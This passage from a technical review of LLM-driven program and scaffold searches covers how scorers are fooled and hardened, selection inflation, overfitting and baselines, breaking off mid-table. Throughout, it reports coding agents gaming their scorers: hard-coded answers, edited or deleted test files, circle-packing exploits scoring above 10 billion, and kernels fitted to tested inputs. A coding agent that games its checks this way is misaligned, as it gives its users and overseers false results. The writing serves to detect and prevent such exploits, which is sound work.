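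Separate processes take time to start and can break legitimate programs. In KernelBench, one form of isolation interfered with candidates that called a graphics library directly, so Zhong and colleagues had to remove that isolation. Isolation also doesn't help when a program returns a wrong answer as its normal output, as when the KV cache policies returned too many tokens.

### Constraint checks and exact arithmetic

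The scorer should test every condition of the task directly, including those that seem too obvious to break, such as the number of tokens a KV cache policy keeps.

Google Cloud also recommends running each candidate twice on the same input, to expose output that depends on chance, and checking for runs that finish in microseconds, which suggests a stored answer. Running each candidate twice doubles the computation needed for scoring. It also rejects legitimate randomised methods, such as simulated annealing, unless they fix their random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. A stored answer is acceptable if the user wants only a mathematical object.

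Numerical conditions need more care, because computers round. Google Cloud lists floating-point edge cases among the ways a search can inflate a score, and it recommends fixed seeds and a later test on held-out data. Neither is a reliable cure for rounding, since a scorer with a fixed seed makes the same rounding error every time. Exact arithmetic with whole numbers or fractions removes the error where the problem allows it. Elsewhere, interval arithmetic can replace each number with a lower and an upper bound that are certain to contain it, rounding outwards at every step. Two circles then pass only if the whole interval for this quantity lies at or above zero:

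```
distance(i, j) - r_i - r_j
```

This test never accepts an overlap, but it rejects some valid packings. Many circles in a good packing touch, so the true value is exactly zero and the interval usually extends slightly below it. Shrinking the radii a little solves the problem, as it did for Lange and colleagues when their packing had to pass an exact check. Interval and exact arithmetic are both slower than ordinary arithmetic, so a search can save time by using ordinary arithmetic for most candidates and the strict test for any that would become the new best.

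### Varied and hidden inputs

A candidate can pass every check on the inputs used during the search and still fail on others. Cheng and colleagues saw this in a task about scheduling jobs on cheap cloud machines that may disappear at any time. When they scored candidates on only one pattern of availability, the resulting programs performed worse. NIST recommends adding tests that are hidden from the agent, for example with different values from those in the tests it can access.

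Advice on random inputs conflicts. Google Cloud recommends fixed seeds, which make scores comparable, while the hardened KernelBench scorer in Zhong and colleagues' work uses unpredictable seeds so that candidates can't work out the test inputs in advance. A scorer can get most of both benefits by drawing one secret seed for the whole run and keeping it out of candidates' reach, though candidates may still adapt to those inputs over a long run.

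*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) measured how well hidden tests detect exploits. It gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, each in a folder with a test script and a file of test cases that the agent could read and edit. For each problem, 30% of the test cases, up to ten, were kept hidden from the agent. Nine problems were ambiguous, meaning the tests rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules. The main comparison ran OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI on every problem, producing 462 submissions.

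Fourteen of these passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. On review, seven were exploits, three were partial methods that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest solutions that were too slow or missed a rare case. Three partial solutions from Claude Code passed every test, including the hidden ones, because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly. However, on the 145 unambiguous problems, no program that hard-coded its answers passed the hidden tests.

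Gabor and colleagues also flagged any change to the test files. This caught six submissions, all from Gemini CLI and all with correct solutions. In five of them, the agent had deleted the test script after passing, apparently as routine cleanup. Flagging edits is therefore a poor way to tell whether a score is wrong, and it is better to make the test files read-only during a search.

The third detector was a language model that read the problem and the final code. Adding hidden tests improved its labelling of exploits so little that Gabor and colleagues used the model judge without them in their later experiments on ten models. A program search can also count hidden-test results towards the score. A program with hard-coded answers then scores badly and is less likely to become a parent, whether or not anyone labels it an exploit.

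### Penalties or outright rejection

A scorer can reject a candidate that fails a check or lower its score. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends scoring candidates in three stages. Code that doesn't run, or that breaks a security policy, should get a score such as -10,000, and AlphaEvolve then ignores that code. Code that runs but fails some tests should get partial credit, so a program that passes four tests out of five scores 0.8. The scorer should measure performance only after these checks. Rejecting a candidate that nearly passes would discard information that the search could use, and the page advises treating even hard constraints as penalties that grow with the size of the violation.

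A large gain elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the score is a program's speed-up minus w times the share of tests it fails. A correct program is twice as fast as the original, while a wrong one is three times as fast but fails one test in five. With w = 1, the wrong program wins by 2.8 to 2, and it keeps winning until w exceeds 5. Google Cloud recognises this risk on its other page and advises raising the weight substantially. But no weight is certain to be high enough unless the score has an upper limit. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports circle-packing exploits that scored above 10 billion, and subtracting 100,000 would barely change those scores.

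A safer rule ranks every program that passes all the tests above every program that fails one, and uses partial credit only to order the failures. Programs that nearly pass can still become parents, but no speed-up makes up for a failed test. ShinkaEvolve is stricter and builds only on correct programs, while OpenEvolve does not have this restriction. In 20 comparisons by Cheng and colleagues (ten tasks, each with two language models), OpenEvolve gave the best result nine times and ShinkaEvolve eight. This is weak evidence about the restriction because the systems differ in many other ways, but it does not suggest that rejecting incorrect programs makes the results much worse.

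### A second agent that looks for exploits

Every check described so far requires someone to foresee the fault, at least roughly. Ishibashi and colleagues tried a more general defence in Vesper, a system in which coding agents write the candidates. After the scorer has rated a candidate, a separate agent reads its code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Vesper bars any suspected exploit from becoming a parent, so it can't spread through the archive.

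The experiments tested this on packing 26 circles, with two runs per setting and a budget of 40 million tokens per run. Some settings let the agents query a database of earlier attempts. The detector always used the cheaper model, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini.

| Model writing the candidates | Database | Detector | Candidates per run | Share flagged | Best valid sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | On | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
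| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | Off | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | On | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | Off | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | On | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | Off | 110 | – | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | On | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | Off | 90 | – | 2.63598 |

The paper claims that detection improved the results for the stronger model, but its figures don't show this. In one pair of settings, the best valid sum was the same with and without the detector, and in the other it was lower with the detector. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the detector also used enough of the budget to cut the number of candidates by about a quarter. For the weaker model it flagged nothing, so its only effect was to use up tokens, yet the best sums differed by 0.009 and 0.024. Differences of that size may be mostly luck,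 and two runs per setting can't reveal a small benefit.

The detector did keep absurd scores out of the results. Without it, both GPT-5.2-Codex settings had a top score above 10 billion, and Ishibashi and colleagues had to discard every score above 3 to report a best packing. Those runs still found packings as good as any in the table. An exploit at the top of the archive evidently does not always ruin a search, perhaps because Vesper divides its archive into five islands and takes 30% of parents from lower-scoring programs.

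Ishibashi and colleagues do not report how many of the detector's flags were correct or how many exploits it missed. They conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, but this remains an open question because they compared only two models on one task. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend in exploitation over time across ten models, and Anthropic's reasoning models exploited the tests less as they became more capable.

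In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues report error rates for model judges. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 missed no exploits and raised one false alarm. With the ambiguous problems included, it missed 2 of 12 exploits (16.7%). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found the same miss rate for GPT-5 on longer tasks. The result on unambiguous problems is weak evidence, because the reported percentages imply only about four exploits there. A judge that misses half of all exploits would catch all four about 6% of the time. The reviewers also read few of the programs that no detector had flagged, so they may have missed some exploits.

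NIST offers advice based on CAISI's work on a tool that searches records of past evaluations for cheating. It suggests starting with reviewers that flag too much, having people check the flags, and then refining the criteria. It also suggests having several models review each case independently, with concrete examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report that the tool found successful cheating in 0.1% to 4.8% of logs, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating, and they treat these figures as lower bounds. The reviewers became more reliable when they could compare an agent's work with the intended solution, but a search on an open problem has no intended solution to compare against.

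Even a good detector struggles against a long search. Suppose it catches 95% of exploits, and a run produces 100 independent ones:

```
chance that at least one gets through = 1 - 0.95^100 = 0.994
```

A single undetected exploit can win the search if its score is high enough. A detector that catches 99% of exploits still has a 63% chance of missing at least one in 100 independent attempts. In the Vesper setting, where the detector flagged an average of 92 candidates per run, a 95% catch rate would mean that it missed about five more.

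Many real exploits are copies of one another, so they are not independent. Copies give a detector more chances to catch an exploit if its mistakes are random, but every copy gets through if it can't recognise that kind of exploit. A second judge also helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to the first's. Two such judges that each miss 5% would together miss 0.25%, which would cut the chance that at least one of 100 independent exploits gets through from 99.4% to about 22%. The improvement would be much smaller if both judges overlooked the same tricks.

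### Attacking the scorer before the search

Fixing a scorer's faults before a search is safer than relying on catching every exploit. Zhong and colleagues first measured how common such faults were. They told three leading models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without solving them, and the models succeeded on 323 (16%) without seeing the scorers' code.

One method for repairing scorers uses three agents. A hacker tries to pass the scorer without doing the task. A fixer then changes the scorer to block what the hacker did, and a solver attempts the task honestly to check that a valid solution still passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out. The hacker can read the scorer's code, and fixers working on related tasks share their repairs.

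Defences built by a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate on one KernelBench task from 62% to 0% over 133 attacks based on published exploits, and from 76% to 0% when it had no hints. Letting the attacker read the scorer's code made a large difference. When it could not read the code and fixers did not share repairs, 52% of the attacks based on published exploits still worked. A user who follows this approach would therefore show the scorer to the agent that tests it and hide it from the model that writes the candidates, as Google Cloud advises.

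These zeros don't guarantee a safe program search. Zhong and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it reported a speed-up of at least 12 times. An exploit that made a true speed-up of 1.5 times look like 2 would not count, but it could easily win a search. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a more varied benchmark, hardening cut the success rate of unhinted attacks from 39% to 17%, and that of attacks based on published exploits only from 50% to 39%. Some tasks can't be fixed this way. One requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion from inside the test environment.

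### When a defence rejects a real discovery

Stricter scorers also reject honest work. On Terminal Bench, the share of legitimate attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65% after hardening. In one debugging task, the fixer added a test that compared a calculation with a reference version, but the test also failed solvers who made a reasonable change to the method.

The result was worse on KernelBench, where the final scorer rejected every legitimate attempt. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a single reference solution. That solution never used the standard function for loading custom graphics code, so it still passed when the fixers blocked the function along with the exploits. The researchers then had a model relax two of the defences, which restored the pass rate to 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% for Claude Opus 4.7 without letting any of the attacks back in.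 A scorer should therefore have to accept several valid solutions that work in different ways before a search starts.

Detectors also flag honest programs, and exploits are rare enough for these false alarms to outnumber them. GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 1% of honest submissions in EvilGenie. If a run of 5,000 candidates contained five exploits, that rate would produce about 50 false alarms. Unusual code is probably more likely to be wrongly flagged, and a real discovery may well look unusual.

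The simplest filter is a cut-off on the score, and its safety depends on how the cut-off was chosen. The circles in a valid packing have a total area of at most 1, so the radii of 26 circles can't add up to more than about 2.88. Discarding scores above 3, as Ishibashi and colleagues did, therefore can't remove a valid packing, although an exploit that scored 2.7 would pass. The CloudCast cut-off of 0.015 was not based on a similar proof.

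A score above a proven limit justifies rejecting the candidate automatically. When a score is surprising but possible, the search can keep the candidate from becoming a parent until someone has read its code. If the candidate turns out to be sound, the search will have run without its best program during the review.

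## Why the winning score is usually too high

Even a scorer with no fault overrates the winner of a search if its scores vary from run to run. Suppose the scorer is right on average, but each score includes some luck L:

```
S(p) = V(p) + L(p)
```

Although luck averages zero over all candidates, the search picks the one with the highest score S, which probably got there partly by being good and partly by being lucky. Selection inflation is the amount by which this luck raises the winner's score above its true performance. It matters most for scaffolds, whose answers change between runs.

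### Fifty equally good scaffolds

Suppose a search produces 50 scaffolds, all with a true accuracy of 40%. Each one attempts 30 questions three times, so its score is an average over 90 answers:

```
standard deviation of one score = sqrt(0.4 * 0.6 / 90) = 5.2 points
expected highest of 50 scores   = 40 + 2.25 * 5.2      = about 51.6%
```

The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The scaffold the search reports therefore looks up to 11.6 points better than it is, even though all the scaffolds are equally good.

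The calculation assumes that the scores are independent and roughly normal, and that all 30 questions are equally hard. The inflation is smaller if the questions vary in difficulty. For example, if each scaffold always solves 10 of the questions and has a 10% chance of solving each of the other 20, its expected accuracy is still 40%, but the standard deviation falls to 2.6 points and the inflation to 5.8 points. The independence assumption is less of a problem here than it was for exploits, because a near-copy of an earlier scaffold adds little chance of finding a new exploit, but its score still varies randomly each time it runs.

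Real scaffolds also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If true accuracies vary around 40% with the same standard deviation as the luck in the scores, the winner's expected score is about 56.4%. Half of its lead over the average is genuine, so its true accuracy is about 48.2%.

The next table gives the inflation in percentage points for equally good scaffolds with an accuracy of 40%:

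| Scaffolds compared | 90 answers each | 300 answers each | 900 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 11.6 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 13.0 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 16.7 | 9.2 | 5.3 |

A longer search raises the inflation slowly. More answers per scaffold lower it, but halving it takes four times as many.

Noise can also make a search reject good candidates. Cheng and colleagues ran three search systems on a network simulator in which data flows start at slightly random times, so the same program can get different scores. One system, GEPA, first compares each new program with its parent on a small sample, and rejected 89% to 97% of new programs on this task. Some of those were surely bad, but Cheng and colleagues blame noise in the comparisons for some of the rejections. They recommend scoring each candidate several times and using the median.

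### The AIME experiment

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) looked for this effect in real scaffold searches. They reused the setup of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold search, in which GPT-4.1 nano answers questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The search scored each scaffold three times on the 30 questions from 2024. The researchers then tested the best-scoring scaffold three times on the 30 questions from 2025.

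The study compared three search methods. ADAS, the method of Hu and colleagues, ran for 30 rounds, with up to 90 evaluations because it can rerun a scaffold to debug it. ShinkaEvolve ran for 75 rounds, about 60 of which produced a scaffold that could run. In random sampling, a language model generated scaffolds without seeing any earlier attempts until 50 had run. The baseline was a handwritten majority vote, in which the model answers the same question five or ten times and the most common answer is returned, with ties broken at random.

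All three winning scaffolds lost more than 10 points between the 2024 and 2025 questions, whereas the majority votes lost only about 5. Nobody had picked the majority vote for its 2024 score, so its loss gives a rough measure of how much harder the 2025 questions were for this model. They may have been harder partly because the model's training data ended in June 2024, after the 2024 competition but before the 2025 one. The scaffolds' additional loss of at least 5 points or so could come from luck in the search or from fitting the 2024 questions too closely. On the 2025 questions, every discovered scaffold did worse than the majority vote.

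To find out how much of this was luck, Gideoni and colleagues ran the winners ten times on both sets of questions. On the 2024 questions, the winners scored lower than they had during the search. A scaffold that had only been fitted to those questions would have kept its score, so luck explains at least part of the loss. The apparent difference between ShinkaEvolve and random sampling also vanished. A run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 0.49 chance of beating a run of the scaffold found by random sampling.

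The size of the effect is plausible too. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that a five-answer majority vote needs more than 60 repetitions of the 30 questions to reduce the standard deviation of its score to 0.5 points. That implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points with three repetitions. With that much noise, the best of 50 equally good scaffolds would score about 5 points too high on average. The match is only rough, because the discovered scaffolds may be noisier than a vote.

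On AIME questions, taking a vote among this model's answers would have worked better than the search. That may not hold for every task. AIME answers are whole numbers, so votes are easy to count, but voting is harder with essays or long programs.

### Spending the scoring budget where it matters

The obvious remedy is to run each scaffold more often, but it is expensive. Scoring one scaffold typically costs $1 to $10, and 60 repetitions would cost 20 times as much as the usual three. Gideoni and colleagues instead recommend an evaluation cascade, which scores every scaffold cheaply and then scores only the most promising ones again with more repetitions. With 50 scaffolds, of which the top 20% go through, the sums are:

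```
ten repetitions for all 50:    50 * 300            = 15,000 answers
cascade:                       50 * 90 + 10 * 300  =  7,500 answers
```

This agrees with their estimate that such a cascade takes half as much testing as evaluating everything thoroughly. The second stage should count only fresh answers, because the survivors were lucky in their first-stage answers. Choosing the highest second-stage score would still inflate the result by up to 4.4 points with ten equally good survivors and 300 answers each, so the final winner needs a separate test. A cascade can also drop the best scaffold if that scaffold is unlucky in the first stage.

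Gideoni and colleagues also recommend comparing whole sets of runs rather than averages. For two scaffolds, they use the probability of improvement, a measure from research on reinforcement learning. If A and B have N scores each, then:

```
P(A > B) = average of s(a_i, b_i) over i = 1, ..., N
s(a, b)  = 1 if a > b,   1/2 if a = b,   0 if a < b
```

One example compares a steady scaffold that always scores 20% with an erratic one that scores 12% in nine runs out of ten and 100% in the other. The erratic scaffold has the higher mean, 20.8%, but the steady one wins 90% of the time. That win rate, called the probability of improvement, ignores how large each win is. Which scaffold is better depends on the use. A company that wants the most correct answers over many runs should prefer the one with the higher mean.

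To choose among more than two scaffolds, they propose the probability of dominance, the chance that one run of a given scaffold beats one run of every rival:

```
P(A1 > A2, ..., AM) = average of s over all N^M ways
                      to take one run from each scaffold
s = 1      if A1 has the highest score alone
s = 1/t    if A1 is one of t scaffolds that share the highest score
s = 0      otherwise
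```

The paper's formula counts only the tied rivals and leaves out A1 itself, so A1 would get full credit for a tie with one rival. The paper's text says that tied scaffolds share the credit evenly, as in the version above. Ten scaffolds with ten runs each give ten billion combinations, so in practice a program estimates the average from a random sample of them.

The measure can favour scaffolds whose scores vary widely. Suppose A scores 40% and 50% in its two runs, B scores 45% twice, and C scores 30% and 50%. Across the eight combinations of runs, A and C each get 0.375 and B gets 0.25. C ranks above B despite its lower mean (40% against 45%), because beating several rivals at once often takes an unusually good run, which B never has.

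Random sampling with both the cascade and the probability of dominance found a scaffold that beat every scaffold chosen without them. But it performed only about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, a design that a person can write in a few lines. The cascade probably accounts for most of the improvement, because it adds new data while the probability of dominance only reanalyses existing runs, but the experiment did not test them separately.

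For final results, Gideoni and colleagues recommend a test equivalent to at least 300 questions, with 95% confidence intervals. On AIME, that means answering the same 30 questions ten times. This is a sensible minimum for measuring accuracy on those 30 questions, but it is a much weaker guide to accuracy on others. In the earlier uneven example, a scaffold always solves ten questions and solves each of the other 20 one time in ten. Ten repetitions reduce the standard deviation between runs to 1.4 points. But across new sets of 30 questions drawn at random from the same mix, the scaffold's true accuracy would vary with a standard deviation of 7.7 points, which only using more questions can reduce.

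### Programs fitted to their workloads

Rescoring a program on the same cases also can't reveal whether it works well only on those cases. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) measured how often searches produce such programs when optimising kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. The 22 tasks came from scientific computing and cryptography. In each round, one of three language models revised the current best kernel, and the search kept the new version if it scored higher on a few known configurations, such as particular input sizes. The instructions required the code to work in general. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego tested the final kernel once on a configuration that the search had never run.

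In 53 of 65 runs, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the starting program on the known configurations. In 16 of those 53 (30%), it missed that mark on the new configuration or gave wrong answers there. Luck explains little of this, since repeated timings of compute-heavy kernels varied by less than 1%. Six of the 16 show the main causes:

| Task | Why the gain did not carry over | Speed on known configurations | Speed on the new one |
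|---|---|---|---|
| Step in a cryptographic proof | Fast path only for the tested degree, 2 | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Three-dimensional Fourier transform | Fast path only for tested sizes | 2.95× | 0.23× |
| Multiplication used in cryptography | Shared routine tuned for the tested mode | 2.10× | 0.34× |
| Sorting numbers into buckets | Method suited to evenly spread data | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| Lookup check in a cryptographic proof | Wrong constant in arithmetic that the search never tested | 36.5× | Wrong answers |
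| Transform over whole numbers | Memory already at its speed limit | 1.40× | 1.01× |

Gallego attributes nine of the 16 failures to tuning for a tested configuration at the expense of others. Another two were wrong on code paths that the scoring never ran, and three used a strategy that suited only the tested data or sizes. The last two were harmless because the hardware had no room for a speed-up on the new configuration, as in the last row. A failure rate on its own therefore doesn't show how many programs are badly fitted.

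Whether a fitted program is a problem also depends on how it is used. The first kernel in the table gives the full eightfold speedup to an engineer whose inputs always have degree 2, but it is slower than the original on inputs of degree 3. Reading the code would reveal that kernel's fast path, but not the problem with the multiplication kernel, which contains no test for a particular configuration. Its new routine overloads the processor's fast local storage when a different mode uses the routine 15 times instead of three.

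The new configuration works as a held-out test only if the model can't find out what it is. Three of the task descriptions named it by mistake, and four winning kernels contained special code for it. These kernels passed the test and count as successes in the 30% figure. When Gallego removed the disclosure and reran the searches, the special code written in response to it disappeared, and one kernel's result on the new configuration fell from 2.31× to 0.68×. Removing the disclosure did not stop a model from guessing a standard value, such as a 256-bit hash width.

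The 30% rate is uncertain. All the runs used one type of chip, with one search per task and model. If the 53 results count as independent, the 95% interval is about 20% to 44%. Gallego repeated three of the searches, and one of the original speed-ups did not recur.

Gallego also derives a limit on how far a search can inflate a score by reusing the same test cases. Let B be the range of possible scores, N the number of test cases, k the number of bits of feedback that the model receives, and b an accepted chance of error. Then, with probability at least 1 - b, the measured score exceeds the true average by no more than:

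```
r = B * sqrt( ((k + 1) * ln 2 + ln(1/b)) / (2N) )
```

Suppose a search runs for ten rounds, the model learns only whether each candidate beat the current best, and the scorer uses three configurations. With a 5% chance of error, r is 1.33 times the range of scores, so the bound guarantees nothing. Reducing r to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations. The real searches gave the model detailed timings, which raises the number needed to about 67,000.

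These worst-case figures assume that the test cases are a random sample of the cases that matter. Gallego proves that some strategy inflates scores at nearly this rate. This does not show that inflation is inevitable, as Gallego concludes, because an actual search need not follow that strategy. In these experiments, 37 of the 53 speed-ups carried over.

The evidence from wider systems research is less clear. Cheng and colleagues warn of programs that hard-code behaviour for narrow workloads, and they cite their cloud-scheduling task as an example. But the appendix they refer to compares searches that used 3% of the training data with searches that used all of it, and the cost savings look much the same. The variety of the data may matter more than the amount. On the same task, they varied how much feedback the model received:

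| Feedback to the model | Cost reduction |
|---|---|
| Overall cost only | 7.7% |
| The five worst scenarios | 13.0% |
| Detailed figures for every scenario | 10.2% |

Cheng and colleagues take the drop in the last row as a sign of overfitting. That fits Gallego's formula, in which more feedback loosens the limit, but the comparison covers only one task, so the drop could also be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues recommend a separate validation set and a penalty for long programs. The penalty discourages large tables of stored answers but would hardly affect a fast path that adds one line.

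Test conditions as a whole can also differ from real use. *FastKernels* (2026) reports that generated kernels with strong benchmark scores often slow down when they run inside the software that serves language models to users. Most benchmarks test a kernel alone, on artificial inputs and a single processor. A held-out test with the same simplifications would miss the slowdown.

### Staged testing in the Darwin Gödel Machine

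Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, faced both luck and overfitting in a search over coding agents that rewrite their own code. They generated 80 agents on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs, and couldn't afford to run each agent on all of it. They used a cascade with three stages:

| Stage | Tasks so far | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | The agent can still edit code |
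| 2 | 60 | It solves over 40% and ranks in the archive's top two |
| 3 | 200 | – |

The best agent solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the starting agent. Luck alone can't explain this 30-point gain. If 80 agents no better than the starting one had each attempted 60 tasks, the expected best score would be only about 12.5 points above their true rate of 20%. However, the final score was measured on 200 tasks that included the 60 used to decide which agents advanced, so selection probably inflated it somewhat.

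A separate search on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, shows the problem more clearly. Agents that solved more than 40% of ten tasks advanced to a set of 50 tasks. The best agent solved 38% of the 50 but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The starting agent, which no search had selected, scored 14.0% on the 50 tasks and 14.2% on the full benchmark, so the 50 tasks were not unusually easy for it. Selection or a close fit to those tasks probably accounts for much of the winner's 7.3-point drop. Chance could also produce a drop that large, because the standard deviation of a 38% score on 50 tasks is about 6.9 points. More than half of the winner's gain over the starting agent remained on the full benchmark.

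Zhang and colleagues then tested each winning agent on the benchmark that had not been used to select it. The agent from the SWE-bench search solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. This is the paper's strongest evidence for a general improvement. Polyglot played no part in choosing that agent, so neither luck in the SWE-bench scores nor code written for particular SWE-bench tasks could produce the gain. The agent from the Polyglot search solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. That 4.5-point gain is much less convincing. If that test used 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points.

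Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents gained general skill and did not merely exploit features of one benchmark. The transfer result supports this for features unique to one benchmark. It doesn't rule out habits that help on both, since both require an agent to change code until automated tests pass. An agent that learned to pass tests while writing code that is hard to maintain could improve on both. The researchers also replaced the language model inside the SWE-bench winner. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% and the winner scored 59.5%. This shows that the scaffold doesn't depend on one model, but it can't reveal overfitting to SWE-bench, because the tasks came from the same benchmark.

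### The flaws of SWE-bench Verified

Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had filtered its tasks to keep only solvable ones. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit that undermines this assumption, according to Epoch AI, a research institute, and The Decoder, a news site. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited the problems most likely to be faulty, so the rate among the others is unknown. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measures coding ability well.

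Both flaws weaken the 50% figure. A test that rejects correct solutions lowers an agent's score, but it also biases the search towards agents whose code happens to meet the test's specific requirements. Training on the problems raises scores. The starting agent and the winner used the same model, so memory should have helped both, but a better scaffold may also be better at getting the model to recall a fix. The audit does not show that this happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in the original search. Zhang and colleagues already thought models had probably been trained on SWE-bench, and they chose Polyglot partly because it was less widely used. The gain on Polyglot from 14.2% to 28.9% does not depend on SWE-bench's tests, and training on SWE-bench problems is unlikely to explain it.

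## Reproducing a result and crediting the right cause

A report of a discovery by program search usually combines three claims: the discovered object is valid, others could repeat the run, and the search method caused the success. Accurate scoring supports only the first.

Anyone who has the coordinates of a circle packing can check whether it is valid without rerunning the search. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) checked two packings of 26 circles that had appeared online with no account of the method. Neither passed their scorer, which allows no overlap. After they shrank the radii slightly, one beat the paper's own best sum of radii by about 10⁻¹⁵. At that precision, the order in which a computer does its arithmetic can decide whether a packing counts as valid. The check did not show how often the searches behind these packings succeed, or whether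 a simpler method would have done as well.

Repeating a run can mean getting the same program, the same score or only a similar score. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) took 36 moments when a search had found a new best program and sent each saved prompt to a language model ten more times. The replays nearly always produced a program that ran, but almost never the original one. Pelleriti and colleagues call the gains broadly reproducible, which seems generous because the median replay reached only 76% of the original score.

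### Two simple baselines

To find out whether the search method caused a success, researchers need to know what a simpler method would have found. Gideoni and colleagues, whose AIME experiment found no discovered scaffold clearly better than a majority vote, also tested two baselines on other tasks:

- **Independent sampling** is the random sampling of the AIME experiment: every attempt starts from the same prompt, and the best program wins.
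- **Sequential sampling** generates a batch of 20 programs, then adds three of those that ran, chosen at random, to the prompt for the next batch. After ten batches it starts again from nothing.

Neither baseline favours high-scoring programs as parents. Sequential sampling does show the model earlier work, so its successes are evidence that elaborate selection is unnecessary, but not that feedback is unnecessary.

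The main comparison used nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper and gave each method a budget of $20 per problem. All methods used Gemini 2.5 models and prompts with few hints. ShinkaEvolve ran for 500 to 800 rounds. AlphaEvolve's published results are included only for reference, because its budget is unknown and was probably much larger.

| Problem (better direction) | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
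|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
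| Ratio of largest to smallest distance (lower) | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. Sequential sampling beat it on four, tied on two and lost on three. The evidence that selection adds little therefore comes mostly from sequential sampling. On the kissing problem, all three methods fell so far short of AlphaEvolve's 593 that the comparison is weak evidence about what a larger search needs.

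The baselines also did well on ten competitions from Kaggle, a site where entrants build models to make predictions from a dataset. Each method had 24 hours and one graphics processor. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a search system built for such competitions, on six of the ten, and independent sampling did so on two. For these competitions, the researchers had to add a step that repeatedly repaired crashing programs, because first attempts almost never ran.

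On ten programming-contest problems from ALE-Bench, with 50 programs per method, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. Those scores come from public test cases, so the eight wins might not all hold on the contest's private cases. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored similar searches on the private cases, two of four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's improvement carried over to the private cases, while ShinkaEvolve's private rating fell even though its public score had risen.

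Sakarvadia and colleagues also compared independent sampling with sequential searches, using the same number of tokens for each. Independent sampling beat some of their 12 search systems but not all. It usually lost on a route-planning problem and usually won on circle packing, and the best system changed with the task and the model. These results make it hard to accept Gideoni and colleagues' broader suggestion that most components of complex systems are probably redundant. Some components may help on particular tasks, but a paper needs a baseline on the same task to show that.

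### One run per problem

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. In a separate test with the same sparse prompt, ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in only one of three runs. Chance may therefore explain both the 2.63598 in the table and some of ShinkaEvolve's losses.

A single run can be misleading. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for code that helps a simulated agent learn. On the hardest task, two of five runs found code that gave success rates of 76% and 69%, while the other three stayed below 10%. An appendix reports all five runs, but the main results use only one.

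Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three search strategies 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 rounds per run. On CloudCast, the data-transfer task, the order of the strategies depended on how many runs a user could afford:

| Strategy | Average score of one run | Best score in 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
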